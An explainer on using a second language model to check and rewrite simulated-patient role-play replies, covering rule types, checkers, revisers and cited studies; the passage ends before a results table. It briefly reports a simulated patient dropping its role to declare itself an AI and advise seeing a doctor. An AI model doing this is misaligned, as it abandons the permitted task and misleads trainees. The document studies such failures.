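# Using a second language model to revise role-play drafts: persona rules, safety rules, and the errors revision removes or adds

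## What it means to revise a model's draft before it is sent

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns which words tend to follow others from a very large body of writing, then produces a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece from likely continuations. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. The text it receives is called its prompt. Besides the user's last message, the prompt normally includes instructions that the company or school running the service adds and the user does not see, along with the conversation so far, which the software adds.

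In draft revision, one model writes a reply, and a second model, or the same model in a separate call, rewrites it to follow stated rules. The user receives only the rewritten text.

One use for this is role-play, where a prompt can give the model a persona, a character with its own facts, knowledge, manner and feelings. Medical schools have taken an interest in simulated patients, chatbots that trainees can practise on. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) includes a prompt for one, which tells the model to become the patient in the attached records and forget that it is an AI. The patient should start with her most prominent symptoms, give further details only when the doctor asks, and object if the doctor asks two questions at once. She must not reveal her diagnosis, because a real patient would not know it yet.

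### Why models break instructions

The software does not enforce such guidelines. They are text in the prompt and only make some continuations more likely than others. Harada (2026), in *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, gave OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini five invented Japanese cases and told it to withhold diagnoses, test results and similar facts until the interview properly called for them. Over 100 interviews of ten ordinary questions each, the model revealed forbidden information about 0.6 times per interview, even though it never left the patient role and its replies matched the case files closely (0.947 on a scale from 0 to 1).

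Models break instructions partly because they are given so many at once. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, which are no longer the newest, on tasks with an average of 6.8 requirements each, mostly on matters such as tone, persona or scope. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements but met all of a task's requirements only 53.0% to 76.5% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows each of seven rules with probability 0.906, and its misses are independent, it follows all seven with probability 0.906⁷, or about one half. Rules on form were harder still. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 on rules a program can check, kept every rule in only 48.4% of tasks that had at most three.

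Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found the same decline in 15 models given one to twelve rules that a program could check. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had a less than even chance of following every rule once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below even odds at three or fewer. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the decline to interference between instructions. Vasileva looked for pairs of rules that fail together and found only weak links, with an average correlation of 0.067 over 601 pairs, which suggests that failures simply accumulate as rules are added. If Vasileva is right, designers gain little by looking for compatible rules and have to make each rule more reliable on its own. Models give no error message when they drop an instruction, so a person or another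 program has to read the reply to find out.

Long conversations make the problem worse, though a typical practice interview may be too short for this to matter. Xu and colleagues saw no effect of length between four and ten user turns. *SEQUOR* (2026) used 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy fell by more than 11% for a single instruction and by more than 38% for several at once, according to Kutomanov's review, *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

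Telling a model not to use a word may work least well when that word is the obvious choice. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious answer. The model still gave the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to use it anyway, and in 44% when it had been almost certain to. These results come from one small model giving one-word answers, so they can't tell us how often a simulated patient would use a forbidden word. But the same mechanism plausibly applies, since a case file full of depressive symptoms makes "depression" a very likely word. When the forbidden word is this likely, Rana suggests filtering the text after the model has written it.

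A simpler remedy is to keep the secret out of the prompt. *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital for testing AI doctors, gave the patient model a medical history and examination findings but no laboratory results or final diagnosis. This removes the easiest way for the model to leak the diagnosis, but a model that reads a textbook list of symptoms can often still name the illness. It also doesn't help the model follow rules on style.

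### One draft and two revisions

In a system with a revision stage, the drafting model writes a first reply, called the draft, usually while playing the role. A rule is a stated requirement on the reply. A checker, which may be a model or an ordinary program, decides whether the draft breaks a rule, and the reviser rewrites it. Some systems pass every draft to the reviser, while others have a gate, a step that selects which drafts to revise and lets the rest through unchanged. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) describes a French virtual patient for medical students that has a gate. A checking model scores each draft for agreement with the patient's file, and only low-scoring drafts go on to a correcting model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in all the roles, 3.6% of the patient's turns went to the correcting model.

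A simulated patient's case file lists depression, but no doctor has told her she has it. Her replies must not name the diagnosis or contain stage directions, which are narrated actions or tones of voice. A trainee asks how she has been, and the drafting model writes: "\*looks down\* I think it's major depressive disorder. I haven't slept properly since March."

A good revision keeps only the second sentence, "I haven't slept properly since March." This removes both breaches and leaves only the patient's own words. Such a revision is a repair, meaning it turns an unacceptable draft into an acceptable reply.

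A bad revision reads, "I have been experiencing persistent sleep difficulties." It too obeys both rules, so a checker that tests only those rules will pass it. But the date is gone, so the trainee no longer learns how long the trouble has lasted, and the woman now talks like a referral letter. The reviser has over-edited, changing parts of the draft that no rule required it to change. The reply has lost role fidelity, its match with what the persona would know, say and feel at that point. If the draft had consisted of only the second sentence, the same rewording would count as damage, a revision that turns an acceptable draft into an unacceptable reply.

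The loss of voice matters to the people who train with such systems. In *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), counselling experts were asked to build simulated patients with GPT-4. They found the patients made from a scenario description alone too articulate and too forthcoming, and one remarked that real patients show a feeling in how they speak instead of announcing it. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* (Ismail, Azman and colleagues, 2026), hospital consultants reviewed dialogues by GPT-5 and rated the patient replies 4.58 out of 5 on average, but their written comments still listed over-explanation and unrealistic patients among the recurring faults. Both groups judged replies that had not gone through a reviser. If the drafting model already tends to write this way, a reviser from the same family of models may well push the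 text further in that direction.

Even the good revision works only for some questions. If the trainee had asked what the patient thinks is wrong with her, deleting the first sentence would leave the question unanswered, and the reviser would have to add something the patient could honestly say, such as that she does not know. Deleting her lowered gaze matters less, though the trainee could have learned something about her mood from it.

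### Blocking, redrawing, selecting and training

Several other techniques also intervene before a draft is sent. Blocking withholds the draft and sends a stock message or nothing. The diagnosis stays secret, but the trainee also loses the remark about March, and a stock message in the middle of an interview breaks the illusion.

Redrawing discards the draft and runs the drafting model again on the same prompt. The second attempt doesn't use the first, so the diagnosis is as likely to appear as it was before. Even if the new draft leaves out the diagnosis, it may not mention sleep.

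Instead of revising a draft, a system can generate several replies and pick the best. This works if at least one reply is acceptable and the checker can recognise it. Xu and colleagues kept a persona-and-tone task only if Claude Opus 4.6 had met every requirement in at least one of up to eight attempts. A single reply from the same model passed 76.5% of those tasks, so picking from several replies could raise the pass rate. However, selection cannot combine the strengths of two replies, while a reviser can keep the good sentences in a draft and cut the others.

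It is less clear whether revision beats selection in practice. In Vasileva's tests, letting a model correct its own answer and letting it retry up to five times each delayed the collapse by only one or two rules. In an older comparison using ChatGPT, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested one revised output against four fresh ones, and human judges preferred the revised output to all four. Both results can hold because Vasileva's programs counted broken rules, while the human judges compared overall quality.

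Revised drafts can also serve as data. In *EMSDialog* (2026), a model revises synthetic conversations between ambulance crews and patients, for instance by having a patient shout or resist where the draft only labelled him "combative". A checker returns comments for up to five rounds, and the process can be slow because no user is waiting for a reply. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, uses written principles in fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Revising a draft before it is sent does not change the drafting model's weights, so its next draft may contain the same fault.

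A reviser that is stronger than the model that wrote the draft may replace the draft instead of revising it. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) found that most of the gain from a stronger reviser on multiple-choice questions came from its answering the question afresh, with little help from the draft. A reviser that did this with the patient above would create a new character instead of correcting the drafted one.

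### Two early methods

Systems were revising drafts to fit a persona before chatbots could follow written instructions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generate, Delete and Rewrite*, used Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk in which a few profile sentences describe each speaker. They trained a separate component for each of three steps. The first wrote a draft from the profile and the other speaker's message. The second judged whether the draft followed from the profile, contradicted it or did neither. Unless the draft followed from the profile, the second component also masked the words that had most influenced its judgement, which made up about 10% of the draft and always included at least one word. The third then rewrote the masked draft using the profile.

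Five annotators judged 200 replies from each system, marking a reply as consistent only if it fitted the profile and was relevant to it. The full method produced consistent replies 49.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for rewriting without deletion, 40.1% for the drafting step alone, and 38.8% for a standard transformer, the type of neural network on which the method builds. Masking words at random before the rewrite gave 40.0%, no better than the unrevised draft, so the gain depended on finding the right words to remove. The full method's replies were not significantly more relevant to the conversation than the standard transformer's, and the method handled only single replies, with no earlier conversation to stay consistent with.

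One of the published examples also shows a weakness. According to the profile, the speaker's mother is a dentist and the speaker is looking for a job. The other person wants to become a physical therapist. The draft answers, "I wish I could be a nurse." This doesn't contradict the profile, but it isn't supported by it, so the system masked "nurse" and produced "I want to be a dentist like my mom." Song and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the new reply does draw on the profile. But the profile doesn't mention an ambition to be a dentist either.

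Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) uses one general-purpose model without special training. Under three separate prompts, the model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times, or until the feedback indicates that the output is good enough. Each rewriting prompt includes all earlier versions and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The prompts are designed to elicit feedback that identifies a particular phrase and proposes a particular change.

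Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. In dialogue, GPT-4's first outputs won the comparison 25.4% of the time and its refined outputs won 74.6%. On a task that asked for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4 rose from 15.0% to 45.0%, with most of the improvement in the first round or two. Mathematics scores changed by at most 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was that everything looked good, which left nothing to revise. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than 5%.

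Specific feedback also helped ChatGPT rewrite text to reverse its sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. In 61% the feedback had proposed an unsuitable fix, in 33% it had put the error in the wrong place, and in only 6% had the model carried out good feedback badly. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often could not revise even with correct feedback, and instead repeated its output or invented further conversation.

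These models are several generations old. The scores are also averages, so many replies could have been better before the model revised them, even though the average rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

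## What counts as breaking a rule: diagnoses, stage directions and leaving the role

Whether a revision repairs or damages a draft depends on the exact wording of the rules. A word search is not enough to enforce "Do not name the diagnosis" or "no stage directions." For the first rule, it would censor a patient who mentions the diabetes she has had for years, and let through one who recites a textbook description of depression without naming it.

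### Four kinds of rule

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) simulated patients in an emergency department and published the thirteen guidelines given to the model. Among other things, the patient had to agree with the medical record, use everyday language, keep sentences to 20 words, reveal details gradually, and avoid describing physical actions or directly revealing the diagnosis. These guidelines need different checks, so it helps to sort them into four kinds.

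| Kind | Example | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | No stage directions; at most three sentences | Length, brackets, asterisks | Whether the marked words narrate an action |
| Knowledge | Nothing the persona could not know | Whether a forbidden word appears | Whether this patient could know or believe it |
| Disclosure | Nothing before the trainee asks for it | Whether a listed fact appears | Whether the question asked for it |
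| Manner | Plain speech, some hesitation | Word counts, fillers, listed jargon | Whether it sounds like this person |

A checker can judge most form rules from the reply alone. For a knowledge rule it also needs the case file, and for a disclosure rule it needs the conversation, because "I drink about four litres a day" may break the rule in the second turn but be the right answer in the tenth. Manner is hard to judge from any single reply, because a patient can sound scripted either by never saying "um" or by saying it in every reply.

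Leaving the role altogether also breaks the persona's rules. A patient who announces that she is a language model breaks a knowledge rule, since the persona doesn't know this. A patient who greets the doctor with "How can I help you?" breaks a rule about manner, since she is talking like a doctor.

### When a patient may name an illness

Kyung and colleagues justify their rule about the diagnosis by saying that the patient would not know it. This makes it a rule about what the patient knows, which is much narrower than "no diagnosis".

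A patient who has had diabetes for ten years knows it, and she should say so when the trainee asks about past illnesses. In *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients*, BaHammam (2026) built two virtual dental patients with GPT-4o, one of whom needed a check-up before radiotherapy. When a group of students typed only "Hi", she replied that she was about to start radiotherapy for her throat cancer. BaHammam listed this as a fault because the patient had taken the lead in the conversation. That is debatable, since many real patients open by saying why they came. Even if it is a fault, the fault is that she mentioned her cancer before being asked. She should still know about it, and a reviser that deleted the word "cancer" from all her replies would ruin the case.

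Patients also repeat what other doctors have told them, as in "My GP thought it might be my gallbladder." This reply is fine if the case file records the GP's remark, and trainees need practice in questioning such opinions. If the drafting model invented the remark, it has added a clue that the case's author did not intend. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge to patients, a checking model must ensure that the simulated patient never offers a diagnosis, even though the chatbot's job is to explain the diagnosis to that patient. A patient who asks "So the pneumonia is gone?" is repeating a diagnosis, not offering one, and the checker must read the previous turns to tell the difference.

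A third patient has been reading online: "I looked it up and I'm sure it's a brain tumour." She is wrong, but a real patient might believe this, and finding out what patients fear is part of the interview. Kyung and colleagues include a distrustful persona who cites online sources against the doctor and an overanxious one who keeps asking about serious diseases. A model can't play either without naming illnesses, so a search for any disease name would constantly flag both. A search for only the true diagnosis would allow their wrong guesses but also block a correct one. The case writer therefore has to decide whether patients may guess correctly. There is some reason to forbid this in PatientSim, because its prompt contains the diagnosis and an apparent guess may have been copied from it.

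The hardest case for a program is a reply that recites the diagnostic criteria without naming the illness. Asked how she has been, a depressed patient answers that for over two weeks she has had low mood, no interest in anything, poor appetite, broken sleep and trouble concentrating. She has all these symptoms and knows about them, so she has broken no knowledge rule. But she has answered five questions when the trainee asked one, and in the language of a manual, which breaks the rules on disclosure and manner. A checker could catch this by counting the facts in the reply that the question did not ask for. The same five symptoms would need no correction if the trainee had drawn them out one by one.

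None of this applies to the rule that a health chatbot must not diagnose its user, which protects people who might act on a wrong answer. Laws on AI systems that diagnose can also be relevant to that rule. The simulated patient's rule concerns what she says about herself and is there to protect an exercise. A reviser that confuses the two rules may delete "I have diabetes" or add advice to see a doctor. Something similar happened without a reviser in *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues, 2024), in which students interviewed a patient played by GPT-3.5. When one student asked what the physical examination showed, the patient replied that it was a language AI and advised the student, who was playing the doctor, to consult a doctor.

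### When a stage direction should stay

Chat users put asterisks around both narrated actions and emphasized words. If a patient writes "It's \*not\* my heart", a program that deletes everything between asterisks will change it to "It's my heart". The program will also miss "(sighs)" and "I look at the floor", which narrate actions without asterisks. So a program can find possible stage directions, but a person or a model has to read them before deleting anything.

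Silence is harder to convey under a rule against all non-verbal cues, like the one in PatientSim. Suppose a trainee asks a patient whether she has thought about ending her life, and she does not answer. The model still has to write something. "No" would misrepresent the case, and "I'd rather not talk about that" is more forthcoming than silence. An ellipsis or "I... I don't know" keeps most of the meaning without describing an action, so the rule should explicitly allow both.

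Trainees can misread such moments. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, told GPT-4 to play depressed patients who were reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects. The simulated patients never denied being suicidal, but some of their answers were very evasive. In 14 of the 23 interviews the researchers examined closely, the students either did not raise suicide or did not explore it far enough. Many students find the subject uncomfortable, but the researchers thought the evasive answers might also have misled some of them. They recommended clearer signs of risk in future prompts.

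A tremor is different because the trainee needs to see it and the patient may never mention it. "\*her right hand shakes in her lap\*" breaks the rule, but in a text chat it may be the only evidence of Parkinson's disease. Deleting it removes a clinical sign, and having the patient say "I have a tremor at rest" gives away an observation that the trainee should have made. Showing the sign outside her speech is better. *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (2025) uses a prompt with a separate list of actions that the patient may take, and BaHammam gave students photographs and X-rays on paper. If a system shows visible signs separately, it can ban every stage direction from the reply. Otherwise, the rule needs an exception for signs listed in the case file.

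### Conflicting rules and vague rules

Some personas make it impossible to follow every rule. Kyung and colleagues tell all their patients to use everyday language, but tell those with advanced English to use highly specialised medical terms. All patients must reveal details gradually, but the verbose persona gives excessive information even when the question is simple. A checker that applies these instructions separately will report a breach whatever the reviser writes.

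One remedy is to rank the rules. Kyung and colleagues, for example, specify that a patient's confusion takes priority over her personality. Another is to narrow one of the rules. The verbose patient could ramble about her job and children but withhold any medical fact the trainee has not asked about.

Vague rules cause a different problem. Harada (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Educational Availability in a Large Language Model-Based Virtual Patient*, told the patient not to reveal the diagnosis or test results "unless appropriately elicited". If a trainee asks, "Has anyone looked into this?" and the patient answers, "They did a blood test and my sugar was high," a strict checker will flag a breach because the trainee did not ask for a result, while a lenient one will accept the answer. The strict checker has raised a false alarm if the author of the case meant the result to come out at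 this point, but the lenient checker has missed a breach if the author wanted the trainee to ask for it. A better checking model can't prevent these errors, because the author's intention isn't in the rule.

This uncertainty also affects counts of breaches. Harada's preprint reports no disclosures of forbidden information in 100 ordinary interviews, whereas Harada's other study of the same model found about 0.6 per interview. In the preprint, the model answered all ten questions in a single request, which may have affected the result. The scoring also relied on matching fixed phrases, which can miss paraphrases.

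The prompt in *CP-Env* is even looser. It tells the patient that she does not need to provide information nobody asked for, so a patient who volunteers everything does not break a rule.

A testable version of Harada's rule would name the fact and the question that opens it:

- The patient may say at any time that she has had a blood test.
- She may say that her sugar was high only after the trainee has asked what the test showed.
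- She may not give the figure, because nobody told her what it was.

Under this rule, "They did a blood test" is a correct answer to "Has anyone looked into this?", and adding the result is a breach. Two readers of the transcript should agree on this, and the rule is easy to split into yes/no questions for a checker. Unlike "do not reveal test results", it also specifies what a reviser should keep.

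Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, propose to build such conditions into the software. Each hidden fact has an opening condition and a trust threshold. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when they are dismissive. The model that writes the replies receives the fact only after the conversation has met both requirements. The project is unfinished and has no results yet. Something still has to judge whether a remark was considerate, so some vagueness remains, but designers would know where to look for it.

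A rule that forbids only extra information can make a simulated patient's answers too short. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Medical Training Evaluation*, used ChatGPT to play a patient with a bowel disease. When asked about vomiting, it also described its stools, which came next in the medical record. After the researchers added an instruction to answer only the question, the replies became plain and short. Wang and colleagues preferred them that way, partly because ChatGPT was also grading the interviews and had earlier credited the student with asking about a previous hospital visit that the patient had volunteered. But a patient who gives the shortest possible answer to every question is also unrealistic, even though her answers don't break the rule.

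### How simulated patients leave their role

Most studies of these failures used a single prompt and no reviser, and many used models now several generations old. In these studies, the simulated patients rarely abandoned the role completely. In the 2024 study by Holderried and colleagues, 28 students asked about 800 questions, and raters judged 97.9% of the answers medically plausible. The patient offered to help the doctor in two answers and called itself an AI in one. More often, its answers were too respectable, as when a man who had been obese for years claimed to eat a balanced diet.

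The same patient also invented facts in 110 of its 195 answers (56.4%) to questions that the script did not cover. Designers disagree about whether this breaks a rule. Wang and colleagues told their patient to deny any illness or symptom that was not in the record, which is easy to check. Kyung and colleagues let the model fill gaps so that the doctor could ask about anything, and four clinicians rated the plausibility of the additions at 3.91 out of 4 on average. Where invention is allowed, a checker should flag a new detail if it contradicts the file or an earlier answer, not merely because it is new.

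Answers beyond the patient's knowledge are harder to spot because they are often correct. BaHammam analysed 16 interviews by groups of dental students. When asked about "unusual tooth morphology", one patient said he had none, which only an examination could establish. The patients accepted dental jargon in almost all the interviews and never asked for clarification. When one group checked whether the patient had understood "parafunctional habits", he correctly explained that the term covered grinding and clenching the teeth. BaHammam suggests that training models to be helpful works against the ignorance the role requires. One person did all the rating, and his two sets of authenticity scores, given two weeks apart, agreed only moderately.

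Patients use jargon as well as accepting it. When Wang and colleagues asked their patient where it felt unwell, it answered "Processus xiphoideus", the anatomical name for the lower tip of the breastbone. They then added an instruction to avoid professional jargon. Holderried and colleagues (2026) warn that instructions like "avoid technical terms" often don't work consistently, and they relied on detailed example answers instead. Kyung and colleagues made the rule more concrete by giving the model sample lists of medical words that the patient does and does not understand. Patients with basic or intermediate English must ask for a simpler explanation when a question is above their level. A program can at least check whether a listed word appears and whether the patient asked what it meant.

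The depressed patients GPT-4 played in that 2026 study tended to seem more ill than they were scripted to be. Medical students held 135 interviews in German, and two experts reviewed every answer in 23 of them. GPT-4 departed from its role in 53 of 778 answers, or 6.8%. The experts had chosen interviews in which students misjudged the case, so the rate across all the interviews may well be lower. Of 34 misleading answers, 33 made the depression look worse. This matters most in mild cases, where one extra symptom can change the diagnosis. All the students who interviewed the severely depressed patient judged the severity correctly, but only 23 of the 48 who interviewed the mildly depressed one did.

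The scripts were partly at fault. Three more experts read the case that its authors had labelled as moderate depression and judged that it described severe depression. All three found that it included loss of interest and changes in appetite, two symptoms the authors had meant to leave out. These symptoms account for 22 of the 53 departures across the three cases, so the model may have been following its script in some of the answers counted as errors. A case file works as a long list of rules, and an ambiguous one causes false alarms just as a vague instruction does.

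Newer models still have trouble with manner. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the clinicians' 1,095 questions and remarks from 21 interviews with people acting as patients. The actors averaged 12.9 words and 1.12 interjections per turn, including fillers and hesitations. Every model used fewer interjections, from 0.48 to 0.96 per turn, even though most wrote longer replies. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the actors' length, while the older Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7 words. According to an automatic classifier, the models also expressed more fear, disgust and sadness than the actors. The researchers did not test whether clinicians or trainees notice these differences.

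*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play depressed people talking to a chatbot counsellor. Their messages averaged between 64 and 319 words, depending on the system, compared with 18 for the human speakers, who were volunteers and actors. The simulated patients also got better too fast. At any point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human speakers were still describing their problems in a stuck, repetitive way, whereas the simulated patients had mostly stopped doing so by about the third. Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of conversations and described the less realistic ones as too polished and self-aware. So a model can exaggerate a patient's symptoms when a doctor is taking a history and still make the patient recover implausibly quickly in counselling.

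Hoang and colleagues ran each model in two simulation frameworks, one of which, Roleplay-doh, already checks and revises replies against principles written by experts. With six of the seven models, Roleplay-doh's replies were further from human length than the other framework's. The frameworks also use different prompts and patient profiles, so revision may not have caused the difference, but it clearly did not make the simulated patients' replies brief.

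## How a draft is checked and rewritten in simulated-patient systems

A revision system calls a model several times for each reply, and each call has its own prompt. The information in that prompt limits what the call can get right. For example, if the reviser's prompt leaves out the case file, the reviser has no record that the patient retired years ago. A complete system has six steps.

| Step | Receives | Returns |
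|---|---|---|
| Draft | Persona, rules, conversation, the trainee's question | A reply |
| Check | The reply, the rules, and whatever each rule needs (case file, conversation) | A verdict on each rule, with a reason |
| Decide | The verdicts | Either "send" or "rewrite" |
| Rewrite | The draft, the broken rules with reasons, part of the case | A new reply |
| Check again | The new reply and all the rules | New verdicts |
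| Fall back | All versions so far, with their verdicts | The reply that the trainee will read |

If the depressed patient's draft reads "\*looks down\* I think it's major depressive disorder. I haven't slept properly since March," the checker should report two breaches, the stage direction and the self-diagnosis, and quote the words that caused them so that the reviser leaves the sentence about sleep unchanged. The system can simply rewrite every reply that breaks a rule, though a designer may prefer to let small breaches through.

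The second check should cover every rule, including those the draft obeyed. A reviser that cuts the diagnosis may fill the gap with "I've had no appetite either." The new line obeys the rule about the diagnosis but volunteers a symptom the trainee hasn't asked about.

If the rewrite fails too, the system can try again, but it has to stop at some point because the trainee is waiting. It can then send the original draft, the version with the fewest breaches, or a stock line in the patient's voice, such as "I don't really know how to explain it." The best choice depends on which rule the draft breaks. Sending the original is reasonable if its only fault is an extra sentence, but not if it names the diagnosis.

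Published systems often combine or omit steps. In *DischargeBench*, one model silently reviews each turn of the conversation for quality, realism and faithfulness, then either approves it or triggers a correction. *Adaptive-VP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has no separate reviser. It lets nurses in South Korea practise with difficult patients, all played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the nurse reads a reply, a module checks whether it is too hostile, serves the training goal, fits the patient's profile, and follows the direction set for that turn, such as calming down because the nurse has just responded well. A reply that fails any of these checks goes back with feedback to the module that wrote it.

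Lee and colleagues also instruct the patient to include non-verbal cues such as "(sighs)", which a reviser following PatientSim's rules would delete. Twenty-eight experienced nurses tried either this patient or one that did not adapt to what they said, and those with the adaptive patient rated it more realistic. But the two versions differed in how the patient adapted, so the experiment does not show whether the final check helped.

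### What the reviser should know about the case

A reviser that receives the whole case file can leak it, just as the drafting model can. Giving the reviser only the draft and the rules avoids this risk and is enough for simple deletions, but the reviser can contradict the file when it has to add something. For example, when the trainee asks the depressed patient what she thinks is wrong, the reviser might write "Maybe it's stress at work" even though the file says she has no job.

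Designers disagree about how much the drafting model should know. *CP-Env* withholds the diagnosis from its simulated patient, while *Beyond the Individual* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the patient the complete case and tells it not to offer medical explanations or diagnostic suggestions. Designers must also decide how much the checker and the reviser should know, and they can give each a different amount of information.

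The checker needs the hidden diagnosis more than the reviser does. It has to be told that a patient has an underactive thyroid to detect that she has described the condition in other words, and the trainee never reads its output. But its feedback can pass the diagnosis to the reviser. Feedback such as "she must not reveal that her thyroid is underactive" puts the diagnosis into the reviser's prompt even if the draft only hinted at it, whereas "delete the second sentence" does not. The feedback should therefore point to words in the draft and add no facts.

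The reviser can then work from a shorter file containing only what the patient could say: her symptoms and their dates, her past illnesses, her medicines, her own theories, and her earlier answers. This suggestion is based on how prompts work, not on an experiment. The case writer must also separate what the patient knows from what she doesn't. A system can reduce that work by retrieving only the parts of the file relevant to the current question, but the reply may then contradict a part the system didn't retrieve.

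The reviser also needs to know how to handle facts missing from the patient's file. Suppose the trainee asks about night sweats and the file does not mention them. The prompt in *Beyond the Individual* suggests "I'm not sure", "I didn't notice" or "I don't have that issue". The last is a denial, which may lead the trainee to rule out an illness. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in online consultations, normally treats missing facts as unknown. The patient may fill in a small detail that fits the case, but only if it would be clearly implausible for her not to know it. If the case summary disagrees with the underlying clinical record, the record takes priority. Without these two rules, a reviser could change a correct "I'm not sure" to "No", or add a mistake from the summary that the drafting model had avoided.

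### Rewriting the whole reply or only the marked words

In a full rewrite, the reviser returns a new reply and may change anything. Alternatively, the checker can mark the offending words and the reviser can return replacements for only those words, which an ordinary program then inserts into the draft. The rest of the draft can't change. With the depressed patient, this would delete the stage direction and the diagnosis and leave "since March" in place. A program might be able to remove the stage direction without a reviser.

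Editing marked words works badly when the fault is not in particular words. If a patient sounds too fluent, the checker would have to mark nearly the whole reply, and if she has ignored half the question, there is nothing to mark. Cuts can also make the remaining text unclear. If the patient's second sentence had been "It started in March" and the diagnosis were deleted, the trainee would not know what "it" was.

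The older persona experiment by Song and colleagues offers some support for marking words, since rewriting after deletion gave more consistent replies than rewriting without it. Louie and colleagues instead gave the reviser more freedom in Roleplay-doh, their system for building simulated counselling patients. In early tests the reviser stayed too close to drafts that were often wrong, so they told it not to paraphrase the draft and allowed it to make significant changes. This is sensible when the reviser changes too little, but it is risky when a draft has one misplaced word, because the reviser can't satisfy the instruction by deleting that word and leaving everything else alone.

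A system could use both methods, editing only the marked words when a draft breaks a rule about form and rewriting the whole draft when it breaks a rule about manner. The checker already reports which rule the draft broke, so the program that makes the decision could also choose the method.

### How Roleplay-doh turns an expert's rules into questions

Roleplay-doh tested revision against no revision, with counsellors as judges. The rules come from counsellors who chat with the simulated patient and praise, criticise or rewrite its replies. A model turns each comment into a general rule. In one example, the patient cheered up as soon as the helper said something kind, and the resulting rule was to answer encouragement with hesitation and doubt. In the main study, 25 counselling experts created 123 rules this way, with a median of five per patient.

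Louie and colleagues added revision after a pilot in which the patients often failed to follow such rules. Four of the researchers each talked to four patients, all played by GPT-4 without revision. They rated every reply from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the rules and suited the conversation. Of 276 replies, 55 (20%) scored 3 or less. Only one researcher rated each reply, so the figure depends on individual judgement, but the faults fell into three recognisable groups:

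- With many rules, or with one rule that made several demands, the patient followed some and dropped others.
- Some replies broke no written rule but were odd in context, as when the patient said "Hi" in the middle of a conversation.
- The patient applied rules where they didn't belong, for example by sounding hesitant about encouragement when the helper had offered none.

Each group led to one module. The first module rewrites the expert's rules as yes/no questions. For example, "Respond in short sentences and avoid terms like 'anxious'" becomes two questions, one about sentence length and one about vocabulary, so a reply can pass one and fail the other. The module must word every question so that "yes" means the reply passes.

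The second module adds questions about ordinary conversation, which experts rarely think to write rules for. It may add up to two general questions, on matters such as relevance, and up to two about specific faults in the draft, such as an unanswered question. These additions could easily reflect the model's assumptions about what makes a good patient, so its instructions forbid assumptions about how the patient or therapist should behave. The paper gives "The patient should be appreciative of the therapist's help" as an example of what to avoid.

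The third module answers each question with yes, no or "not applicable". For example, if the therapist hasn't suggested an activity, a rule about responding to suggested activities does not count against the patient. The "not applicable" option prevents false alarms, but it can also cause the checker to miss a real breach. Under the prompt, the model may choose it whenever any part of a question is irrelevant, and must not split conditional rules into parts. One irrelevant clause can therefore exempt a long conditional rule from the check.

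Each reply takes three model calls. In the first, GPT-4 drafts the reply from the patient's description, the rules and the conversation. It is told to write the patient's next line in a dialogue because, in early tests, telling it to be the patient led to more lapses into the voice of an AI assistant. The second call generates the questions from the rules, the therapist's message and the draft. The third uses the patient's description, the conversation and the draft to answer each question with a reason, and writes a new reply if any answer is "no". Louie and colleagues separated the second and third calls because a longer prompt made the answers less reliable.

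The model checks the draft, decides whether to change it and rewrites it in a single call, and no step checks the new reply. If the model can't write a better reply, it is instructed to return the original. This is usually tolerable in counselling practice, where the worst outcome tends to be an unconvincing patient, but it would be a poor fallback for a medical case in which the original reveals the diagnosis.

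The reviser's prompt also contains rules that no expert wrote. For every patient, the new reply should show feelings indirectly instead of naming them, and it should not become wordier or more coherent unless a question requires it. These rules address faults that counsellors had complained about, but a reviser's prompt can also change a persona without the case's author knowing.

### What revision changed in Roleplay-doh

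Louie and colleagues' main test of revision used 40 turns from the user study's logs that showed one of the three kinds of fault. They had developed the prompts on 20 other faulty cases. Five methods each produced a reply for every turn, and three expert counsellors ranked the replies without knowing which method produced which. The table compares the full method with no revision, based on the majority vote of the counsellors.

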